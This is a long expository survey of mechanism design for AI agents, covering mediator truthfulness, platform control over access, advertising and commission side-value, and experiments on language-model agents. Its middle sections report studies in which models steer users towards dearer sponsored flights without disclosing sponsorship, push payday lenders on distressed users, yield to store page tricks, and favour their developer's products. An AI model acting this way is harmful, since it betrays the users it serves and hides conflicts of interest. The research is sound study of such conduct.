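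With mediators, we cannot expect truthfulness to be a dominant strategy. In an example with one user, one assistant and two possible places, the assistant does best to correct a user who names the wrong place, and the user does best to lie to an assistant that always swaps the two. Neither has a report that is best whatever the other does, even though they want the same thing.

Babaioff and colleagues therefore use a weaker requirement, *two-sided incentive compatibility*. Honesty must be a dominant strategy for each user if their mediator is honest, and for each mediator if its users are honest.

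This requirement can increase the total distance that users travel. Suppose two assistants represent 101 users each. The first has 51 users at the western end of the line and 50 at the eastern end, and all of the second's users are at the eastern end. A meeting in the east requires 51 people to travel the length of the line, while a meeting in the west requires 151 to do so. But the first assistant's users would travel slightly less in total if the meeting were in the west, so the assistant would claim that all 101 are in the west if that helped. To keep the assistant honest, the mechanism must choose the same place as it would if the claim were true.

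The mechanism then faces an apparent tie between two groups of 101. If it chooses the west, total travel is almost three times the minimum. If it chooses the east, total travel is just as high when the second assistant has the divided group instead. Choosing a point in between does not improve the worst case. A coin toss requires 101 journeys on average, about twice the minimum.

As the groups grow, these factors approach three and two. Babaioff and colleagues prove that no mechanism with this form of truthfulness can guarantee lower factors, and they construct mechanisms that achieve both bounds. The deterministic mechanism takes the median location of each mediator's users, then takes the median of those medians, weighted by group size.

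The problem gets worse if assistants report to other assistants. If honesty must be each party's best choice when everyone else is honest, no mechanism with two layers of mediators can guarantee a limit on the loss. Taking medians layer by layer keeps total travel within seven times the minimum, but it satisfies only a much weaker condition, under which mediators treat the reports they receive as true.

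This matters when several agents must make a joint choice without payments, and it shows that removing side-value would not be enough to make such choices efficient. It does not affect an agent that books a hotel for one user.

### Control over who reaches the seller

Liu and colleagues' revenue-seeking platform adds power over access, because it decides which bids a seller sees.

Suppose the seller runs a second-price auction with a minimum price of $30, and two agents would bid $50 and $40. The seller should receive $40. But the platform can sell one agent the exclusive right to decide which bids go through. That agent forwards only its own bid and gets the item for $30, so the platform can collect the $10 that the seller loses.

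The same thing happens with any other auction without randomness. Whoever controls the bids will send the seller the cheapest combination that wins the item, so the auction is equivalent to posting a price at the lowest payment for which the seller would ever sell. Liu and colleagues prove that randomising does not help the seller either, if the distributions are regular.

The platform treats the seller's price as a cost and adds its own profit margin. The table shows the effect when there is one buyer, whose value for the item is uniformly distributed between $0 and $60, and the item costs the seller nothing. The earnings and the buyer's gain are averages that include cases where the buyer doesn't buy.

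| Who sets the price first | Seller's price | Platform's fee | Chance of sale | Seller earns | Platform earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No platform | $30 | – | 1/2 | $15 | – | $7.50 |
| Seller | $30 | $15 | 1/4 | $7.50 | $3.75 | $1.88 |
| Platform | $15 | $30 | 1/4 | $3.75 | $7.50 | $1.88 |
| Both at once | $20 | $20 | 1/3 | $6.67 | $6.67 | $3.33 |

If the seller moves first and charges $30, half of the buyers can afford the item. The platform then earns the most by adding $15, which drives away half of those buyers. The seller and the platform together earn $11.25, less than the $15 the seller would earn alone, and buyers are also worse off because of the higher price.

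Whoever commits to a price first earns twice as much as the other. More generally, if all bidders' values come from the same distribution with a monotone hazard rate, the first mover can secure at least 23% of what the seller could have earned without the platform. The second mover has no such guarantee. If everyone knows the buyer's exact value, for example, the first mover can take almost all of it.

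When the buyer's value follows a distribution with more extreme values, the seller can lose almost all its profit even if it moves first. Suppose the chance that the buyer's value is at least *x* is *x*^−1.1, for *x* between 1 and a very high cap. Without the platform, the seller would charge 1 and always sell. With the platform, if the seller charges 1, the platform adds a fee of 10 and the seller earns about 0.07 on average. Liu and colleagues treat 1 as the seller's best price, but 1/11 is slightly better. The platform then adds 10/11, the buyer always accepts the total of 1, and the seller earns about 0.09. Their conclusion still holds, because the seller's share falls to zero as the exponent approaches −1.

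With this distribution, both companies do worse if they set prices at the same time. Each would respond by charging ten times the other's price, until the total reached the cap and almost nobody bought.

### Adding side-value

Side-value can reduce the harm from a platform's profit margin. Suppose an outsider pays the platform $20 for data whenever a sale goes through. In the uniform example where the seller moves first, the seller raises its price to $40, but the platform drops its fee to zero because it wants the sale. The buyer pays $40 instead of $45, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

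A commission that depends on which option the agent chooses is more dangerous, because it can reward the operator for misleading the user. In the earlier example, a fixed price of $30 for switching from A to B gives the user and the operator an average gain of $3.75 each. Suppose the terms also let the agent book B without compensation when A is full, and users cannot check whether A is full.

The operator can then always claim that A is full. This is a safe deviation because hotels do fill up. The operator collects an average commission of $30, users lose an average of $30, and the $7.50 total gain disappears. The harm comes from the combination of side-value and lost commitment, since a passive intermediary would have no reason to lie about A and one bound to its rules could not.

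Users who suspect the lie can check hotel A's website, but then they lose some of the convenience they wanted from the agent. They can also compare what the agent told them. If two users asked for the same night and the agent told only one that A was full, they might discover the lie. Akbarpour and Li show that fewer deviations are safe when participants share information afterwards.

AI agents have considerable power over messages, because they talk to each user privately and can search without showing the user everything they find. They can also narrow the user's choices. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent whose instructions favour certain sellers and limit the options even when a lower price is available. Agents have less power over prices wherever users can see what the merchant charges. Power over access, in Liu and colleagues' sense, requires more,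 since their platform is the only route to the seller. An agent platform would have that power if a merchant accepted orders only through it, but not if a traveller could book directly with the hotel.

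## What side-value do AI agents earn, and do they act on it?

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company's finance chief put the rate at $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion figure assumes that holiday-level revenue lasts all year, so it may be too high. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August.

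ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users, so $3 billion a year is at most $3 per user, or about 6 cents a week. The amount per person who sees ads is higher, because ChatGPT doesn't show them in every country. Still, at $3 a year, ten years of advertising to one user would earn only as much as the $30 hotel commission in the earlier examples.

### Advertisements, stores and data

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), OpenAI's ad system turns the conversation into search queries to find matching ads and uses a language model to interpret the chat and nominate candidates, while a separate system writes the replies. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the ad system also runs auctions among advertisers. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites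 an audit which found that ChatGPT shows ads below its reply, separate from the generated text.

If this separation holds, advertisers cannot buy a place in the answer itself. OpenAI could still earn more from some replies than from others, because the ads depend on the conversation and advertisers would presumably pay more to reach a user who keeps talking about a purchase.

Google started earlier. In May 2025 it put ads in the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and by December it had extended the ads to eleven more countries, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026).

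Amazon runs both a store and a shopping agent. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) describes Amazon's Buy for Me feature, which shows customers products from merchants outside its marketplace and lets them buy those products. In the paper's model, shoppers without AI compare only the products the platform hosts, because finding others takes too much effort. An agent lets them compare more products, but the platform that supplies it may earn more from some than from others. The platform's side-value is then the difference in profit between two sales, even if nobody pays a commission.

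MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* compares an agent provided by a platform to rented bowling shoes. The agent works well on that platform, but the platform has strong incentives to put its own interests first. The alternative is for users to bring their own agent, but if that agent is also funded by advertising or commissions, the same question arises about the company that provides it.

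The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* argues that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are building agents into products that already dominate their markets, and that these companies serve shareholders rather than users. The institute, which campaigns against monopolies, bases its argument on the companies' motives and doesn't establish how often their agents act on those motives.

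The side-value an agent earns from user data is harder to estimate. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026), agents keep what they learn about a user across sessions, tools and platforms, and no rule or standard procedure makes companies disclose their conflicts of interest. Outsiders therefore rarely know an agent's side-value for a particular request. Liu adds that nobody can currently measure how far any given travel agent steers its customers.

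### Models told about a sponsor

The language model inside an agent doesn't receive the commission. The operator's interest can affect the model's choice only through training, instructions, or the information the model sees. Most experiments have tested instructions.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking site. The operator's standing instructions, given in the system prompt, encouraged the model to favour airlines that pay the site a commission, but left the decision to the model. In the main experiment, the model had to recommend one of two flights with comparable schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user, and picked the sponsors at random each time so that a model's bias towards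 certain airlines would not distort the results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials. The last two columns of the table cover only the replies that mentioned the sponsored alternative. All figures are averages over the user types and reasoning levels tested.

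| Model | Recommends the dearer sponsored flight | Presents the sponsored alternative more favourably | Does not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 96% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 64% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 36% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 19% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 2% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the more expensive flight least often of these five, but it almost never disclosed that a flight it mentioned was sponsored. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open about sponsorship and the most biased in its advice. A test of disclosure alone would have ranked Grok above Claude, which is the wrong order for a user who cares about price.

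Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights in any model's replies. Most of the newer models also stated the price. The steering worked mainly through selection and emphasis, which a user cannot detect by checking whether each sentence is true.

The travel blog View from the Wing objects, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, that the models were simply following instructions, and that the experiment therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT or Gemini steers real customers. The second point is correct, because the experiment shows what happens if an operator writes such a prompt, not how many operators do.

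But obedience doesn't explain all the results. Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interest, only in the company's, or equally in both. Many models shifted in the expected direction, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often under nearly every instruction, in many cases above 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended it much less often, whichever party the prompt favoured. An operator can't rely on a sentence in the system prompt to make an agent loyal, at least with these models.

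The models also recommended the more expensive flight more often to users who seemed well off (64% of trials) than to users who seemed poor (49%). View from the Wing considers this reasonable, since a richer traveller may be willing to pay more for a better airline. But the sponsors were chosen at random, so the sponsored airline was no better on average, which weakens that defence. A richer user may feel the loss less, but measured in money, as in the hotel examples, both lose the same amount.

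### Does the size of the commission matter?

An intermediary that maximises its income books whatever pays it most. Wu and colleagues tested how closely models resemble such an intermediary by telling them the commission rate (1%, 10% or 20%) and the user's wealth, which ranged from $400 to $200,000. They then fitted the models' choices to the equation

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*rc*ₛ.

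Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored flight and the other flight, *w* is the user's wealth, and *r* is the commission rate. The coefficient β measures how much the model responds to the user's loss, and γ measures how much it responds to the company's gain. α measures its general inclination towards the sponsored flight.

β was positive for most models, so they recommended the more expensive flight less often when it would take a larger share of the user's money. Their response to the commission was less consistent. γ was close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro and negative for several models. Wu and colleagues caution that a model that recommends the sponsored flight nearly every time has little room to do so more often when the commission rises.

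So these models seem to have treated sponsorship as a reason to favour a flight, largely regardless of how much money was involved, and mostly did not behave like an operator that compares payments. That can be worse for total value than a calculating agent with an interest in both sides. In the main experiment, the sponsored flight costs at least $500 more, while a 20% commission brings in at most $300. If we leave the airlines out of total value, as in the hotel example, the cheaper flight is efficient in every trial, even counting the full commission.

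Some recommendations made no commercial sense either. When users could afford only the cheaper flight, models still recommended the more expensive one in 21% of trials on average. When users could afford neither, the rate was 32%, and it exceeded 90% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning.

### What a request for a table can do

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on twelve models, ten of them open-weight, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. The rate of sponsored recommendations ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. Wu and colleagues had tested only two of these models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, noticeably less often than in the original study. Maier and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.

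They also tested a way to protect the user. The user first asked for a neutral comparison table, in a prompt of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), and then asked for a recommendation. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open models and from 53.0% to zero for the two OpenAI models.

The request probably works because it puts the two prices side by side, which makes the one that is twice as high hard to justify. But the table can include only information that the agent has and does not withhold. In this experiment, the prompt listed both flights and did not tell the model to hide either. If an operator removed cheap flights from the search results, the table could still be neutral in presentation but would list only expensive flights.

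Payday loans were the exception. Maier and colleagues told the models to promote three lenders, and the user described money troubles. The ten open models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. A program counted these by searching for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan", so it would also have counted warnings against them. A manual check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the rate by less than 2%. Someone in distress who asks what to do isn't choosing between two similar products, and Maier and colleagues don't expect comparison shopping to help here. They see safety training as the only remedy.

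The replication also shows that grading errors can greatly change such percentages. In the first attempt, the language model that graded the replies ran out of space before giving its verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%. In another error, the grader read the word "sponsoring" in the models' private reasoning, which users never see, so the models appeared to hide sponsorship in 3% of cases instead of roughly 96%.

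### Do people follow the advice?

A biased recommendation does not harm a user who ignores it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,012 people chose e-books, with one book in five randomly designated as sponsored. Participants chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with ordinary search results and 26.8% of the time with a chatbot that merely listed sponsored books first, a difference that was not statistically significant.

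According to Liu's account of the experiments, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade them. A subtler form of persuasion still raised the share by 13.8 percentage points over listing sponsored books first. Most participants didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them.

It is less clear whether they lost anything. The participants could exchange their book for cash, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded did not do so significantly more often than the others. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that the cash offer was $1 and treats this result cautiously, because a choice between a book and a dollar doesn't measure how well the book suits the reader. So in the hotel example, a large change in bookings doesn't by itself show that the user loss *d* is large.

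Liu's *TourMart* makes a similar comparison for travel, but uses language models as the travellers. One model writes a message about a trip, either with a prompt about the site's commissions or as a plain list of facts. A second model reads the message as the traveller and rates how suitable, trustworthy, risky and urgent the offer seems. A fixed formula adds these ratings to the trip's value minus its price, and the traveller accepts if the total passes a threshold. In the main setting, the message can shift the total by at most 5% of the traveller's budget, or $30 on a budget of $600.

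In 143 such pairs, the commission prompt increased acceptances by 7.7 percentage points when a Qwen model played the traveller and by 3.5 points when a Llama model did. The Llama result became statistically significant only after Liu extended the test to 270 pairs, where the difference was 3.0 points. Liu chose travellers close enough to the threshold that a message could tip them, so the effect over all bookings would be smaller. The comparison also can't separate the effect of commissions from that of salesmanship, because the list of facts contains no sales language.

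### Steering without an instruction

*CAVEAT* (2026) studies shopping agents that have no instruction to favour anyone. The store, not the agent's operator, has the side-value, and it tries to influence the agent through page design. It can put preferred products at the top, attach discount badges, display favourable reviews or preselect extras. The agent can still re-sort the results and decline the extras.

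On a test store without these tricks, GPT-5.6-Sol-low bought the best product every time. When the store put its preferred products in slots near the top, labeled "sponsored", the rate fell to 63.3%. The agent bought one worse product in none of 60 trials before the researchers moved it into a sponsored slot, and in 48 of 60 afterwards. The position evidently outweighed any deterrent effect of the label.

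An agent can therefore steer its user even when its operator gains nothing. The advertising income then goes to the store, and an operator that cares only about its fee may still deliver a poor choice. Better models might resist, but the user cannot tell that from the label alone.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* cites related experiments. Wadi and Ma vary which party a shopping agent is delegated to. Allouah and colleagues found that shopping agents respond differently to a sponsored label than to a platform endorsement. The paper itself is about the questions an agent asks before recommending anything. An agent that asks about breakfast but not the morning commute could make hotel B look better than hotel A without saying anything biased about either.

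A model can also favour its own developer. *The Quiet Bundling* compares coding agents choosing a software kit for calling a language model. Anthropic's Claude picked Anthropic's kit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex almost always picked OpenAI's. Each such program can bring the model's developer paid usage, so the choice has side-value even though no third party pays for it.

The models may have these preferences because they saw more examples of their own company's products in training, rather than because they want to earn money for the developer. When the researchers told each agent that the other company's product was the better option, Codex mostly switched, while Claude kept choosing Anthropic's at about the same rate. When asked to design a system for evaluating AI output, the models also tended to choose their own model as the main judge. The effect on the user is the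 same whether the preference comes from design or habit, and a rule against selling recommendations would not cover either case.

### Advertisements in the agent's tools

An agent that searches for hotels usually calls other companies' software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is a standard for connecting agents to such tools. A tool's server returns text, which may contain ads, and the model selects what to pass on to the user.

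In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues measured how common advertising is on tool servers. They contacted 332,130 server addresses, of which 101,363 responded without asking for a login, and called the tools that seemed safe to use. Only 579 servers, or 0.57%, showed any sign of advertising, and 226 returned actual ads. Among tools that users install on their own computers, the share was 0.04%. These figures are lower bounds, since nearly 160,000 addresses required a login and the study captured only ads triggered by its own queries.

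When ads do occur, they are often hard for the model to recognise. Of 6,499 ads, 9.3% carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the ad. About 65% of the links hid their destination. Many were affiliate links, which earn the server's owner a commission when someone buys through them. Some may accompany results the tool would have returned anyway, in which case the owner earns money without changing the agent's choice.

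The ads followed the user's request closely on some servers and hardly at all on others. Repeating a query produced nearly the same ads. When Pouryousef and colleagues kept a query's subject but added an intention to buy, the overlap between the two sets of ads dropped by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the amount of disclosure stayed the same.

The researchers found 173 advertising networks that target agents, but tool owners had inserted the ads themselves on about half of the 226 servers. To remove this side-value, an agent's operator would therefore have to check each tool or stop using that tool, because refusing to deal with a few large networks would not remove the ads that owners inserted.

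### Do language models bid as the theory predicts?

The mechanisms in the earlier sections work only if each party chooses the report that benefits it most. Many of those parties may soon be language models, which might not report honestly even when honesty benefits them most.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, gave agents private values and ran sealed-bid Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auctions, in which bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. They held 30 auctions with each of two models. One model bid its exact value in every trial. The other did so in 3.3% of trials, though its bids were usually close. With both models, the bidder with the highest value won every auction.

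Small errors matter little in such auctions. In the hotel example with Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, suppose that *d* is $20, commissions are uniform between $0 and $60, and the user's agent reports $22. The user loses only when the commission is between $20 and $22, and the average loss is about 3 cents per request. A report of $40, an error ten times as large, would raise the average loss a hundredfold to $3.33. The second model's inexact bids are therefore a weaker objection to these mechanisms than its 3.3% rate of honesty suggests.

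When two agents bargained in free conversation, they reached a deal in about 97% of trials with one model and 93% with the other. With a fixed format for offers, the rate was 100% for both models. A three-party task of dividing items fairly produced usable results in only 4.2% of trials. The experiments cover two models and simple tasks, so they show that truthful bidding varies by model, but not how common it is among agents in use.

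A model may also reveal its user's value without reporting it. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a language model shopped for a consumer using a written description of that person. The seller's side could infer the consumer's willingness to pay from the conversation alone, and its estimates rose nearly one for one with the true amount. An agent could bargain flawlessly over the price and still reveal the user's limit by describing what kind of person the user is. The next section discusses whether user values remain private in the sense that the theorems require.

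### What control over an agent's context is worth

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, extend the concept of a block producer's maximal extractable value to AI agents. They define *generative extractable value* as what a party can gain by controlling the order of actions, the messages that agents receive, or the agents' context. The context is all the input a language model has when it produces an answer, including instructions, search results and earlier conversation.

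Control over messages includes control over order, and control over the context includes both. A party with more control can still do everything it could do with less, so the value it can extract can't fall as its control widens.

The e-book experiments can give a rough idea of how much an operator could earn by steering users. Suppose one hotel in five pays the operator a $30 commission per booking, and guests respond to steering as the book buyers did. If guests chose at random, the operator would earn $6 per guest on average. The table shows how much more it could earn by steering them. The last row assumes that the operator removes every hotel that pays no commission from the agent's search results and that every guest still books.

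| What the operator controls | Share of guests who book a sponsored hotel | Extra commission per guest |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the list | 26.8% | $2.04 |
| The agent's messages as well | 61.2% | $12.36 |
| Everything the agent sees | 100% | $24.00 |

The gains depend on the baseline. Compared with ordinary search, where 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book, the gain in every row is 72 cents smaller. As with the default in bargaining, someone has to decide what would have happened without the control. A search engine would still have some order of results if nobody paid for it, but for an AI agent there may be no natural answer.

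The measure also leaves out users' losses. The operator would earn the same extra $24 whether guests hardly noticed the difference between the hotels or lost $50 each. Sun and colleagues define a separate property, *persuasion robustness*, which an agent has if it always gives the same report in response to messages with the same facts, however persuasive their wording. Removing hotel A from the search results could earn the operator the full $24 without violating this property, because the agent would have different facts.

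## Do AI services meet the assumptions of the two theorems?

AI services violate most of the assumptions of the two theorems. Sometimes this makes an efficient choice possible, but in other cases the impossibility still holds or the loss gets larger. The last two columns of the table show the effect on Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem about bargaining and on the theorems of Bahrani and colleagues about active intermediaries.

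| Assumption | Does it hold for AI agents? | Effect on the bargaining theorem | Effect on the active-intermediary theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can pay per request | Mostly not | A free service loses more than the theorem predicts | A free service is already the case that remains; only the welfare loss matters |
| Side-value is private and has no known limit | For undisclosed deals and data, less so for published commissions | A narrower range reduces the subsidy | A known limit makes fees possible |
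| Only the user knows the user value | Less and less | The subsidy shrinks and the operator's share grows | The operator's knowledge can replace bids if it can charge for what it knows |
| User value and side-value are independent | Doubtful | Efficiency becomes possible with large side bets | None, since the theorems do not assume it |
| The parties deal only once | Often not | Efficiency becomes possible if enough further requests are likely | Reputation can align interests but guarantees nothing |
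| The operator cannot change the payment rules | No | None, since the theorem covers all rules | The operator has more ways to deviate |
| One number describes what a user wants | No | Usually still impossible | Still impossible |

### A price for each request

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying ones, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), so roughly nine in ten pay nothing. Users with a flat subscription pay nothing extra for one more request. The Free plan and the Go subscription both have ads, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*.

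A free AI service is what Bahrani and colleagues call a *trivial* mechanism, in which users never pay and the intermediary picks whatever it values most. Their theorem against charging users therefore does not constrain it. Their welfare theorem is the relevant one, because the operator may pass over a choice worth a great deal to the user for one that earns the operator a few cents.

An agent that charges users nothing can still get truthful answers to some questions. A user who prefers hotel A has no reason to say otherwise. But if the agent weighs the user's loss from B against the commission, every user who prefers A does best by claiming a loss of $60, because the claim doesn't change what they pay. The agent can therefore learn which hotel the user prefers but not how strongly, and it needs to know both to pick the efficient hotel.

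Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem allows payments in both directions, so a free service loses more than the theorem implies. In the hotel example, with *d* (the user's loss from B) and *s* (the commission) uniform between $0 and $60, choosing efficiently gains an average of $10 over always booking A. The best unsubsidised bargaining gains $8.44. If no money passes between the user and the operator, they gain nothing. Private information accounts for only $1.56 of that $10 loss, and the lack of payments accounts for the other $8.44.

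By contrast, developers who build on a language model usually pay a metered fee based on how much text it processes. An operator with enough side-value from a request would rather waive this fee than lose the request, so a customer who suspects this has a reason to hold out for a discount. Bahrani and colleagues found this problem in charging users. A metered fee also does little to offset the incentive a commission creates, because the operator earns about the same fee whichever hotel it books.

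When an agent buys something, the user pays a price, but the money goes to the merchant. OpenAI's agents, called dots, can make purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, and OpenAI takes no cut for now (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). Shahidi and colleagues note that human agents often charge a percentage of the transaction. An AI agent paid this way would earn more from a more expensive purchase, so its fee would affect the choice just as a commission does.

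### What outsiders know about the side-value

In the model of Bahrani and colleagues, the side-value can be any amount, and only the intermediary knows it. How well this describes an AI service depends on where the service's money comes from.

OpenAI sells its ads by a relevance-weighted, second-price auction, according to its advertiser guide *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. In a typical such auction, the ad with the highest product of bid and relevance wins, and the advertiser pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Suppose hotel B bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.8, and a rival bids $6 with a relevance of 0.5. B wins with a score of 4 against the rival's 3, and pays $3.75 per click.

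Users who know this rule still don't know the bids. Prices range from $3 to $22 per click, and OpenAI has published no benchmarks to explain the gap, according to *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads, Advertisers Still Don’t Know* (Osmundson, 2026). Advertisers used to set a maximum bid, which limited what OpenAI could earn from one click. OpenAI is replacing these caps with targets for the average cost, according to *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets* (Southern, 2026), and these targets do not limit the price of any single click.

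But side-value influences a choice only if it differs between the options. If an ad below the reply earns the same amount whichever hotel the reply recommends, the operator has no more reason to steer the user than a passive intermediary has. Such income could even serve as the outside subsidy that efficient bargaining needs, but it is far too small. ChatGPT's advertising revenue is at most $3 per user per year, as calculated earlier, so the $10 subsidy for one hotel request would take more than three years of a user's ad revenue.

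Users know more about *s* when commission rates are published. Suppose a room costs $200 and users know that hotel B pays a commission of between 10% and 20%. Then *s* lies between $20 and $40, and we can treat it as uniform over that range, with *d* still uniform between $0 and $60. The average gain from choosing efficiently is now $7.78. By the subsidy formula, efficient bargaining requires $4.44 of outside money, or 57% of the gain, compared with 100% under the wider range.

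Simple rules also do better. If the operator pays $20 for every booking at B, it never loses on the deal, and the third of users with a *d* below $20 accept. The total gain is $6.67, or 86% of the maximum. The best fixed price achieved 75% when *s* could be anywhere between $0 and $60. Because the limit of $40 is known, this arrangement also works when the operator controls the booking, if the rules again make it pay that limit for overriding a refusal.

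A user who knew the exact commission could even demand nearly all of it. The parties would then choose B whenever *s* exceeds *d* by more than a few cents, and the user would get almost all of the gain.

Undisclosed deals provide no such limits. A hotel may pay a bonus for every tenth booking, and data has no list price. The assumption of Bahrani and colleagues fits these sources of side-value well, so their theorems apply in full.

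### When the agent already knows what the user would pay

Both theorems assume that only the user knows the user value. An agent that has read the user's messages may be able to estimate it fairly well. ChatGPT's ad system can already use past chats if the user has turned on personalised ads, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*.

Zhang (2017), in *Resolving Informational Inefficiencies In Bilateral Trade*, studies a broker with imperfect information about both sides of a trade and shows that efficient trade can become possible without a subsidy. Zhang's main example divides each party's range into thirds, and we can apply it to the two hotels. Suppose a coordinator knows whether *d* is in the lowest, middle or highest third of the range from $0 to $60, and knows the same about *s*. It can then use these rules:

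- If *d* is in the lowest third and *s* in the highest, B is always efficient. The coordinator charges the operator $40, pays the user $20 and keeps the other $20.
- If *s* is in the third just above *d*'s, B is again always efficient. The operator pays the user the amount that separates the two thirds, which is $20 or $40.
- If both are in the same third, the coordinator uses Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which cost it an average of $3.33.
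- If *d* is in a higher third than *s*, the agent books A.

The coordinator makes $20 in one request out of nine and loses $3.33 in three out of nine, so its average surplus is $1.11 per request. It already knows the thirds, so it doesn't have to reward the parties for revealing them. The coordinator in Eilat and Pauzner's model ran a deficit because it had to pay those rewards.

Under these rules, the coordinator loses money when *d* and *s* are in the same third. Zhang proves that different payments produce the same choices without the coordinator ever losing money.

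The information has to be fairly precise and cover both parties. If the coordinator knows only which half of its range each number is in, efficient agreement still requires a subsidy of $2.50. If it knows nothing about *s*, the subsidy is $4.44 when it knows *d* to within a third of the range and $1.45 when it knows *d* to within a tenth, and approaches zero as its knowledge of *d* becomes exact. This one-sided case may be more realistic, since software that can read a user's email cannot necessarily read the operator's contracts.

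A better-informed broker also takes more for itself. In the hotel example, a profit-seeking broker that knows only the two ranges produces an average gain of $5 and keeps half of it. Under Zhang's formula for the most profitable rules, a broker that knows the thirds raises the gain to $7.59. It keeps $4.07, and the user and the operator share $3.52, so everyone does better than before. A broker that knows both numbers exactly produces the full $10 and keeps all of it.

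The operator of an AI agent is usually the party that learns about the user, and it also collects the commission. Suppose the operator makes the user a single offer for accepting B, and the user can take it or stay at A. An operator that knows nothing about *d* except its range offers half of the commission. If *s* is $30, it offers $15, and a user with a *d* of $20 refuses. If it instead knows that *d* is between $18 and $24, it offers $24, and the user accepts. The table shows the average results.

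| What the operator knows about *d* | Total gain | Operator gains | User gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it is between $0 and $60 | $7.50 | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| Which half of the range it is in | $8.44 | $5.63 | $2.81 |
| Which third | $9.17 | $6.48 | $2.69 |
| Which tenth | $9.91 | $8.65 | $1.26 |
| The exact amount | $10.00 | $10.00 | $0 |

A little knowledge of the user's loss helps the user, because the operator stops making offers that are too low to succeed. More precise knowledge lets the operator pay barely more than the loss. Total value keeps rising as the user's share falls, so someone who cares only about efficiency would want the agent to read everything, while the user would want it to learn only roughly which half of the possible range the loss falls in.

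An operator can also avoid the limits set by the theorems of Bahrani and colleagues if it knows what each request is worth to the user and can charge that amount. It then collects the whole user value in fees. Its fees plus its side-value equal the total value, so it prefers the efficient choice, and nobody has to bid. But a free service that cannot charge for what it knows has no reason to act on it. And if users realise that their messages determine the price, they may start to write as if they cared less, which turns the messages into bids and brings back the original problem.

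### Side bets on correlated values

Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that a user's *d* reveals nothing about the operator's *s*. This is doubtful for hotels, since one that guests like less may have to offer a higher commission to fill its rooms. Crémer and McLean, and later McAfee and Reny, showed that a designer can use such correlations to remove the parties' information rents by adding to each report a side bet that is fair only if the report is honest.

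Suppose *d* is either $10 or $40 and *s* is either $15 or $45. B is efficient except when *d* is $40 and *s* is $15. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average gain is $11.25, but the parties' information rents come to $15, so efficient agreement requires a subsidy of $3.75.

Now suppose that *d* and *s* are both low or both high in 60% of requests, and that a coordinator pays users the loss they report whenever the agent books B. A user whose *d* is $10 could report $40. The agent would then book B only if *s* is $45, which has a 40% chance. The user would gain $30 from each such booking, or $12 on average.

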